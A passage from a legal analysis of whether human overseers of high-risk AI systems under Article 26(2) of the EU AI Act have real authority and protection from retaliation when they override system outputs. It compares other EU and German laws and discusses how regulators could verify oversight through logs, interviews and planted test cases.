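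No-fault review should therefore still allow overseers to be disciplined for carelessness and bias. Carelessness may show in a single file, such as when the caseworker never opened the employer's letter. Bias is harder to detect, because an overseer who helps only applicants from a familiar background may have a plausible reason in every case. The agency would have to compare similar claims from different groups, including refusals that the overseer accepted, since a biased overseer can also discriminate by leaving the system's errors uncorrected for some applicants.

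An agency that punishes honest mistakes can still satisfy the narrow reading of "necessary authority", but on the broad reading it breaches Article 26(2) if fear of punishment would deter a reasonable caseworker from overriding the system. Blame from outside is less clearly the agency's responsibility. But if a newspaper attacks a caseworker for a reasonable override and managers respond by opening disciplinary proceedings, the managers have made the caseworker's situation worse when they could have avoided doing so.

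## Is an overseer protected from retaliation for departing from the system?

Nothing in the AI Act expressly forbids the employment agency from disciplining a caseworker for a reasonable override. Article 26(2) requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary authority, but it does not address what may happen to them once they use it. An EU law on app-based work from the same year describes overseers in almost the same words and also bans retaliation against them.

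### Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), protects people who oversee automated decisions from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing this work. It covers companies that organise people's work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms, whose software often assigns jobs, sets pay and suspends accounts. Article 10(2) requires these platforms to have enough people to oversee such decisions, with the competence, training and authority that the task demands, "including for overriding automated decisions".

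Suppose an employee of a delivery platform reviews accounts that the software has flagged for fraud, and reopens one because the courier's phone had only lost its signal. The platform may not dismiss the employee, reprimand them or move them to a worse job for doing so. This protection applies even if the override turns out to be wrong. It also covers more than overrides, so an overseer who reports that the software seems to discriminate should be protected too. An employee who reopens accounts as a favour to friends is not really exercising the oversight function, so the platform can presumably still discipline them.

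The overseer's protection is weaker in court than it appears in the text. Article 23 lets people who do platform work demand written reasons for a dismissal. If they show facts that suggest retaliation, the platform generally has to prove that it had another motive. But this applies to couriers and drivers, not to the office employee who oversees the software. If the platform says it dismissed the overseer in a reorganisation, the overseer has to rely on the rules of proof in national law.

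### Two inferences from the AI Act's silence

A deployer would argue that the EU's legislators knew how to protect overseers and chose not to in the AI Act. The timing supports this. The Commission's December 2021 proposal for the Directive already protected overseers who overrode automated decisions. In 2022, the Council wrote the duty that became Article 26(2), and it negotiated both laws with Parliament. The legislators also considered retaliation when drafting the AI Act, since Article 87 protects people who report breaches of it.

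The Directive's wording also supports the deployer. Article 11 requires platforms to name contact persons who explain automated decisions to workers. They must also have the "competence, training and authority necessary to exercise that function", but Article 11 does not protect them from dismissal. If authority already included protection, the separate protection in Article 10 would be unnecessary. Against this, a contact person mainly explains decisions, which is less likely to annoy an employer than reversing them.

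An overseer would argue instead that the Directive only spells out what effective authority implies. The word "including" presents the power to override as part of authority, and Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act contains the same power. Recital 47 of the Directive mentions the power and the protection one after the other, as parts of one arrangement for human oversight. On this view, the legislators added the protection so that overseers could use the power.

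The two laws also have different legal bases in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Directive rests partly on Article 153, which lets the EU legislate on working conditions. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, which lets the EU legislate on the internal market but excludes provisions on "the rights and interests of employed persons". The Act's drafters may have left out job protection because they doubted they had the power to include it, rather than because they thought overseers should not have it.

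The AI Act's lack of a basis in Article 153 TFEU only partly explains why it does not ban retaliation against overseers. The GDPR and the EU's whistleblower directive have no basis in that article either, yet the GDPR forbids employers to penalise data protection officers for doing their job, and the directive protects employees from retaliation. The legislators could probably have written a narrow ban into the AI Act if they had considered it necessary for effective oversight.

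The dates give little support to either side. The AI Act is from June 2024 and the Directive from October, and a later law is normally weak evidence of what legislators meant by an earlier one. But Parliament had approved the Directive's text in April 2024, so the two were nearly contemporary.

The deployer is right that Article 26(2) does not give overseers a personal right to keep their jobs. Such a right would need rules on who can claim it, what they must prove and what they receive, and the Act has none. On the broad reading of "authority", however, a deployer that punishes warranted overrides breaches its own duty under Article 26(2). An agency that reprimands caseworkers for correcting wrong refusals would therefore risk a fine, although the fine would not remove the reprimands from their files.

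### Data protection officers

Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the GDPR and monitors whether they comply. Under Article 38(3) of the GDPR, the employer may not instruct the officer on how to perform these tasks, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them.

The Court of Justice interpreted Article 38(3) GDPR in *Leistritz* in June 2022. A German company had dismissed its data protection officer, who was also its head of legal affairs, because it was moving both functions to an outside firm. German law allows employers to dismiss such officers only for serious cause, even when the reason has nothing to do with data protection. The Court accepted this stricter rule as long as it did not stop a company from removing an officer who could no longer do the job. It read Article 38(3) itself more narrowly, as protecting the officer's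 independence in the role rather than general job security, which is a matter of social policy.

Like a data protection officer, an overseer has a task under EU law that protects other people and may inconvenience the employer. But a court could not easily extend Article 38(3) of the GDPR to overseers. In *Krohn*, a 1985 case about import licences, the Court allowed reasoning by analogy only if the two sets of rules were very similar and the gap was incompatible with a general principle of EU law. The two roles are too different for such an analogy. A data protection officer advises and checks other people's work, while an overseer decides on the agency's behalf whether a claimant receives a benefit. A large agency may have hundreds of overseers, and freeing them all from instructions would also weaken its accountability to voters.

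German law can protect people from retaliation without freeing them from instructions. Operators of certain industrial plants must appoint emissions officers. Section 58 of the Federal Immission Control Act bars the operators from disadvantaging these officers for doing their job, but does not exempt the officers from instructions. Company doctors and workplace safety specialists are protected from retaliation and also free from instructions under section 8 of the Occupational Safety Act, at least when they apply their expertise.

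| Role | Free from instructions? | Protected from adverse treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer under Article 26(2) of the AI Act | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Overseer under Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Data protection officer under the GDPR | Yes | Yes |
| German company doctor or safety specialist | Yes, in applying their expertise | Yes |
| German emissions officer | Not mentioned | Yes |

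The emissions officer is the better model for AI oversight. Under that model, the agency can keep its power to instruct caseworkers on the law but cannot punish one who applied the rules honestly and disagreed with the software. German practice is to state freedom from instructions explicitly, so it is hard to find that freedom in Article 26(2), where the German text requires only the necessary "Befugnis" (authority).

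### Whistleblower protection

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. An employer may not dismiss or demote them, withhold a promotion or give them a bad appraisal because they made a report. If they suffer a disadvantage after reporting, a court presumes it was retaliation unless the employer shows duly justified grounds for it.

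These rules seldom cover an override. The whistleblower directive protects someone who passes on information about a breach of the law, but a caseworker who grants a claim against the system's advice is deciding a case rather than passing on information. There may also be no breach to report, because the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, not infallible, and one wrong recommendation does not show that anyone has broken the Act.

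A caseworker can still become a whistleblower, for example by reporting through the agency's internal channel or to a public authority that a manager told the team never to override the system. Once Article 26(2) applies, such a report concerns a likely breach, and the caseworker is protected if they had reasonable grounds to believe the report was true, even if an investigation later finds that the manager had been misunderstood.

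The protection covers the report, though, not the overrides that came before it. If the agency then disciplines the caseworker, it may say that it objected to twelve overrides and would have imposed the discipline even without the report. The caseworker could answer that warranted overrides are not "duly justified grounds" for discipline. That is a good argument, but the caseworker would have to show that the overrides were warranted, which again depends on the meaning of Article 26(2).

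Reporting is also too drastic for routine disagreements. An overseer may need to disagree with the system twice a day and can't be expected to accuse the employer of breaking the law each time.

### Dismissal law and works councils

For most overseers, ordinary employment law will matter more than any of these special rules. It differs widely between Member States, and Germany is an example of a country where it is fairly protective.

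In a German workplace with more than ten employees, an employer can generally dismiss someone who has worked there for more than six months only for a reason connected with their conduct, their personal capacity or the needs of the business. An employer that relies on conduct must normally have given a warning first, and the employee can go to court to have an unjustified warning removed from their file. A single honest override that the written procedure allowed is unlikely to be misconduct.

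Section 612a of the Civil Code goes further and forbids employers to disadvantage employees for lawfully exercising their rights, even through lesser measures such as withholding a bonus. It is uncertain whether this protects an override. The caseworker could argue that the agency had given them a right to override the system. The agency could reply that section 612a protects only rights the employee holds against the employer, and that the caseworker was using the agency's own decision-making power, much as a company's buyer does when choosing a supplier. Article 26(2) would help the caseworker if courts accepted that it requires overseers to have real authority.

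An overseer who departs from the system against orders takes a bigger risk. The Federal Labour Court decided in 2017 that employees need not follow an unreasonable instruction, even while a court is still considering it. But an employee who refuses and is wrong about the law may lose their job. Few caseworkers will want to test the meaning of "necessary authority" this way. Civil servants must normally use their own objection procedure instead of refusing.

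Dismissal law gives the least protection to people whose employer can harm them without dismissing them. An agency can let a fixed-term contract expire, move someone to a less interesting team or promote a colleague instead. The former Robodebt staff who described pressure over targets were mostly contract workers. An overseer on a six-month contract may have the same formal powers as a permanent colleague but much more reason not to use them.

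Works councils, which employees elect to represent them, can deal with some of this in advance. Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer has another purpose for it. Software that records which loan officer overrode which output will therefore usually need the council's agreement.

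The works council can therefore ask for a written agreement that the bank will not use override records in appraisals or discipline, except where there are signs of carelessness or bias. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. This right has limits, and in January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer could not see what they did there. A deployer of a high-risk system will find it harder to argue that it cannot see what its staff do, since the AI Act requires it to keep the system's logs. Staff councils in German public bodies have similar rights, so a caseworkers' representative could seek the same terms.

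National law could also close the gap directly. Under Article 2(11) of the AI Act, Member States may keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and may allow collective agreements to do the same. A parliament could copy the protective sentence from Article 10(2) of the Directive and apply it to every overseer of a high-risk system. The wording of Article 2(11) is not limited to workers whom AI monitors or evaluates, and an overseer whose overrides are logged is often one of them anyway. Article 2(11) also weakens the deployer's inference from the Act's silence, because it shows that the legislators expected much of workers' protection to come from elsewhere.

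### Doctors and judges

Professional rules already limit what an employer can demand of some overseers. The model code for German doctors, which the regional medical chambers turn into binding rules, forbids doctors to accept instructions from non-doctors on medical decisions. A hospital's commercial director therefore cannot order a radiologist to follow the AI's reading of a scan. A senior doctor can still direct a junior one, and the code does not protect a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert.

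Judges have the strongest protection. Germany's Basic Law makes them independent and subject only to the law. In a 2021 judgment against Poland, the Court of Justice set a limit that applies throughout the EU: the content of a court decision may lead to disciplinary liability only in exceptional cases of serious and inexcusable conduct. A judge who wrongly rejects an AI system's assessment of the evidence therefore cannot be disciplined for that mistake alone. According to Recital 61 of the AI Act, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain a human activity.

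Even judges are not fully protected from pressure to work faster. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted in 2017 that a court president may in principle criticise a judge's output, in a case about a Karlsruhe judge who completed far fewer cases than colleagues. But the president may not demand a workload that judges in general could not manage properly. The same distinction would suit volume targets for other overseers.

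Most overseers have neither status. Loan officers, recruiters and benefits caseworkers will oversee many of the stand-alone systems in Annex III, and they do not belong to professions with their own rules on independence.

### Late transposition and the Quality Jobs Act

The protection in Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive is not yet available in most of the EU. A directive has to be written into national law, and Member States had until 2 December 2026 to do this. The next day, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four had missed the deadline. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having implemented the directive and reported that about half of the other countries were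 debating legislation. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, which is listed with these three in the keywords of a Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

Germany is among the latecomers. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, recently had to ask the federal government to present a draft bill. The delay matters to overseers because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If a delivery platform dismissed a German overseer today, the overseer could not sue directly under Article 10(2), although national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

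A wider law may follow. In December 2025, the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules for all workplaces on algorithmic management, which means using software to direct, monitor or evaluate workers. It insisted that oversight must not be "merely a formalistic exercise" and again asked for people with competence, training and authority. It also wanted future rules to be consistent with the Platform Work Directive, which would be a good reason to include the Directive's protection for overseers. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*, the Commission committed to very little in its reply.

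The Commission has since made algorithmic management one of five subjects of its planned Quality Jobs Act. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) announced a consultation of unions and employers until 28 September and a proposal later in the year. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) wrote on 30 November that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. It had apparently not appeared by 5 December, so it is too early to tell whether it will protect human reviewers. According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the Commission has not confirmed whether there will be one directive or several laws.

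Aloisi and De Stefano want the new law to guarantee workers an independent human review of decisions about them. That guarantee should include protection for the reviewer, because a reviewer who can lose a promotion for disagreeing with the system is not independent of the employer. Such a law may take years. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline for national laws to implement it. At the same pace, rules proposed in December 2026 would take effect at the end of 2031, four years after Article 26(2) of the AI Act starts to apply.

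The Quality Jobs Act may also leave out many overseers. If it follows the Platform Work Directive, it will cover people who oversee decisions about workers, such as a personnel manager who checks automated shift plans or performance scores. The caseworker at the employment agency oversees decisions about claimants, and the loan officer oversees decisions about borrowers. Both could remain without express EU protection unless the new law covered every overseer of a high-risk system. Their own Member State could also protect them, as Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows.

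## How could a regulator check that an overseer's authority is real?

A regulator checking whether overseers are free in practice to depart from an output needs evidence of how managers behave. That evidence takes longer to collect than a written procedure and is easier to hide.

### Who would check, and with what powers?

Each Member State must appoint market surveillance authorities to enforce the AI Act. For a bank's credit-scoring system the authority is normally the financial supervisor, and for police systems the data protection authority. None of them can enforce Article 26(2) yet because, according to a document published by the Council of the EU, no system counts as high-risk until the postponed chapter applies.

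The authorities' powers come mainly from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. Article 74 of the AI Act extends these powers to deployers, and the July 2026 amendments to the Act left that article unchanged. An authority can demand documents relevant to compliance, inspect premises without notice and order an organisation to end a breach. But the 2019 law was written for goods such as toys and machines, and its list of powers does not include a general right to question employees. An authority that wants to interview caseworkers may need a power under national law or the agency's cooperation.

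The new Article 75a gives the Commission's AI Office a more explicit power to ask staff for explanations during an inspection and record the answers. However, the AI Office mainly supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It supervises the deployers of these systems only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. If the employment agency bought its system from such a provider, the AI Office would check whether the provider had built a working override function, and the national authority would check whether the agency's managers let caseworkers use it.

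Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request documentation on the high-risk systems in Annex III. They used to have the right to request it directly, but under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, they must go through the market surveillance authority, which obtains the material from the deployer where necessary. The right covers information created or maintained under the Act, so an agency might argue that it excludes appraisals and performance targets because they are ordinary personnel records. An equality body would then need powers under other laws, which Article 77 leaves intact.

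If the documents do not show whether someone's rights were infringed, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. A test could show that the software treats older applicants unfairly, but it would be unlikely to reveal that caseworkers are afraid to correct it.

About a fifth of these bodies reported problems to the Commission, such as legal changes affecting their independence or intimidation of their leaders, according to The Brussels Times' *Fundamental rights bodies face rising threats as EU calls for urgent reforms* (2026).

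### Fines and complaints

Under Article 99(4), a breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, contains the same rule. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 million is €600,000.

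Member States decide how far these fines apply to public authorities. The employment agency might therefore face no fine in one country and a large one in another. A regulator could still order it to end the breach, and national law may provide for warnings.

When setting a fine, authorities must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, how many people it affected, and what organisational measures the deployer had taken. An agency that let managers punish overrides despite staff complaints would be in a worse position than one that had tried to prevent this.

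Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including a caseworker, a trade union or a rejected claimant, can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not require it to investigate every case. Complaints may still be its best way of choosing which deployers to inspect, because few people outside an organisation know how its managers react to overrides.

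### The guidance so far

In its September 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS states that operators have agency only if they "do not fear implicit or explicit consequences" for overriding the system. It recommends regular external audits that cover people as well as software, including whether the organisation's culture encourages staff to challenge outputs. This is close to the broad reading of "authority", but the EDPS says the paper does not offer a legal interpretation.

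In May 2026 the EDPS followed this with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The EDPS asks whether the operator's task description explicitly includes overriding the system, whether there is a maximum workload per shift, and whether the organisation records and analyses all overrides. It also asks for "stop-the-line" authority, meaning operators can halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a wider fault.

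In the checklist, this protection from reprisal covers only halting the system. For overriding a single decision, the items are written authority and an accessible button. An organisation could tick all of these boxes and still penalise a caseworker for correcting one refusal, though this would go against the 2025 paper on which the checklist builds. Another item is a way to resolve cases where an operator disagrees with a high-confidence output, if necessary by referring them to senior management. If managers used this routinely, operators would in effect need approval to override the system.

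The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS warns that it is not designed for formal compliance assessments. The agency could use parts of it, but a national authority could not treat an unmet item as a breach of the AI Act.

The Commission is preparing a document that some deployers will have to complete for the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27. Public bodies and private providers of public services must do this assessment before they first use most systems in Annex III. So must deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI only for hiring generally does not have to do one.

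On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Office developed the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and it is open for feedback until 15 January 2027. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), and deployers will have to use the final version and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

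Article 27(1) does not mention the overseer's authority. Point (e), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, requires the deployer to describe how it implements human oversight measures "according to the instructions for use". The agency could arguably satisfy this by describing the override button and naming the team that uses it. The assessment would be more useful to a regulator if the final template also required deployers to state who must approve an override and whether overrides count in appraisals.

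Article 99(4) does not list Article 27, so each Member State has to decide the penalty for a missing or poor assessment. A separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover applies to giving an authority misleading information, but only in reply to a request. An authority that doubts a description of human oversight should therefore put its questions to the deployer in writing.

The Commission does not appear to have published a draft of the guidelines it must issue on Article 26, and the amended Article 96 sets no deadline for them. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that these were due on 2 February 2026 and came late. Guidelines on Article 26 would carry some weight in enforcement, because Member States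 must take them into account in their rules on penalties.

The European standard on human oversight also appears to be unfinished. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how standards bodies are developing the AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). A finished standard would be of limited help to deployers. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the design requirements the standard covers, such as those in Article 14, but no such presumption exists for the deployer's duties in Article 26.

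### Documents and approval rules

Without official criteria, a regulator would have to develop its own test. It could start with role descriptions, written procedures and approval rules, which show who has formal authority. If no overseer may override the system, the regulator needs no further evidence of a breach.

An inspector should also log in with an ordinary caseworker's permissions and try to override a test case. Caseworkers may be unable to use the software to make overrides that the written procedure allows, or the override button may only send a request to a manager.

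A deployer can easily produce good documents without effective oversight. It could copy the Act's wording into every job description while managers tell staff in meetings not to override the AI's outputs. It could also name as overseer a senior official who has full authority but never sees a case. An inspector can detect such an overseer by comparing the names in the documents with the user accounts that handled the outputs.

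### Logs of departures and their outcomes

Logs show whether overseers ever override the AI's output and what happens when they do. For each case, the regulator would want to see the AI's recommendation, the final decision, any request for approval and the result of any later appeal or audit. A series of refused requests, or a sudden fall in overrides after a new manager arrived, would be worth investigating.

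A low override rate may mean that the system is usually right, so the regulator must also check the outputs that overseers accepted for errors. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling, for example, 10% of logs and including both favourable and unfavourable decisions. For an office of 20 caseworkers who each decide 8,800 claims a year, that would be 17,600 files, far too many for an outside inspector. But a random sample of 300 accepted refusals, at 15 minutes each, would take only 75 hours. If 15 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

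A deployer that expects scrutiny of its override rate can raise the rate with harmless changes, such as moving the start of a benefit by a day. Staff can also avoid recording an override by changing the information they enter until the system gives the answer they want, as some Polish counsellors did. The inspector should therefore read some overridden files and check whether staff edited the input just before the final recommendation. Even a careful sample can show only that errors got through and can't explain why they did.

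### Targets and appraisals

Targets, bonus rules, appraisals and disciplinary files show what an overseer stands to lose by overriding the AI. The regulator could also ask for the figures managers see each week, which show what managers monitor. It would be a bad sign if these figures counted each caseworker's overrides but not the AI errors they accepted.

The regulator could also compare how managers treated caseworkers who often departed from AI outputs with how they treated other caseworkers. Worse appraisals might reflect careless work, so it would be fairer to compare caseworkers whose decisions independent reviewers found equally accurate. In a small office, a few unusual cases could still distort the comparison.

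Managers can keep pressure out of the files by criticising people only in conversation. They can also give an override count a neutral name, such as a "consistency score" that falls whenever a caseworker disagrees with the system. An inspector should therefore ask how the deployer calculates each score.

### Confidential interviews

Interviews are the best way to learn about spoken instructions and whether staff are afraid to override outputs. Specific questions work better than asking people whether they feel free to override. An inspector might ask a caseworker to describe the last output they thought was wrong, what they did about it, who found out and what happened next. If several people interviewed separately describe the same warning from a manager, that is much stronger evidence than one complaint.

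The deployer should not choose the interviewees or have a manager in the room. The regulator could draw names at random from the staff list and add people on temporary contracts and some who have left. Managers may still coach their staff, and employees may protect a good employer or use the interview to pursue a grievance, so the regulator should check the interviewees' answers against the logs and appraisals.

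Confidentiality is hard to guarantee. In a team of four, a manager may recognise who spoke from the details of a case. In AI Office proceedings, the company can see the case file under Article 75d, except for any confidential information in it. The safest approach is to use interviews to identify documents to request, and to base the decision on those documents as far as possible.

### Planted wrong outputs

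A regulator can test overseers' behaviour directly by arranging for them to receive outputs that it knows to be wrong. Airport security already uses a similar method called Threat Image Projection. The EDPS paper describes how the software inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable intervals and tells screeners whether they spotted them.

This measures attention more than authority, because a screener who reports a suspicious bag is doing what the employer wants. A caseworker who leaves a planted error in place may not have noticed it, or may have been afraid to correct it. To tell which, the regulator could also give caseworkers similar files in a private exercise, with the same time per file, and send no individual results to their managers. If caseworkers reject many more wrong outputs in private than at work, they probably expect consequences for rejecting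 them at work. Both sets of files should include correct recommendations, or someone who rejected everything would appear to do well.

People may also be more alert in an exercise, which would exaggerate the difference. The authority can reduce this effect by telling staff that invented files will appear in their ordinary work, without saying when.

The claims must be fictitious, and the agency must stop any resulting letter or payment. The EDPS checklist likewise accepts planted anomalies only if they do not harm operators' performance or affect individuals. The AI Act does not expressly let an authority enter fictitious cases into a deployer's system, so the authority would probably need the deployer's cooperation. Managers would then have a chance to relax targets or encourage overrides during the test. Spreading the fictitious cases over several months would make those changes harder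 to sustain.

### The caseworker's agency under inspection

Suppose an authority inspects the caseworker's office and a second office of the same agency. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Evidence | Caseworker's office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Written right to override and working button | Yes | Yes |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions among 300 accepted refusals | 15 | 15 |
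| Overrides in appraisals | Counted against staff | Not mentioned |
| Interviewees who had knowingly let a wrong refusal stand | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Planted errors overridden at work | 24 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Planted errors rejected in private | 48 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

An inspector who looked only at the procedure, the software and the logs would find no difference between the offices, but the other evidence does show one. In the caseworker's office, staff rejected 80% of the planted errors in private but only 40% at work. With 60 files in each setting, the margin of error on that gap is about 16 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If each setting had only ten files, the margin would be about 39 points and the same gap would be weak evidence.

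The overseers in the caseworker's office can recognise a wrong refusal, such as one that ignores a former employer's letter, but they expect an override to count against them. On the broad reading of Article 26(2), the office has therefore not given them the necessary authority. On the narrow reading, the regulator would have to rely on a lack of "necessary support" instead.

In the second office, caseworkers did about as badly in private as at work, so fear is probably not the main problem. They may need training in reading the documents, or more time per file. That office may also be in breach of Article 26(2), but telling its managers to tolerate more overrides would achieve little.

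The authority could order the caseworker's office to remove override counts from appraisals and to review accepted recommendations as well as overridden ones. Six months later it could plant new files. If managers had changed the appraisal form but still criticised people for overriding, staff would probably continue to reject far more errors in private than at work.
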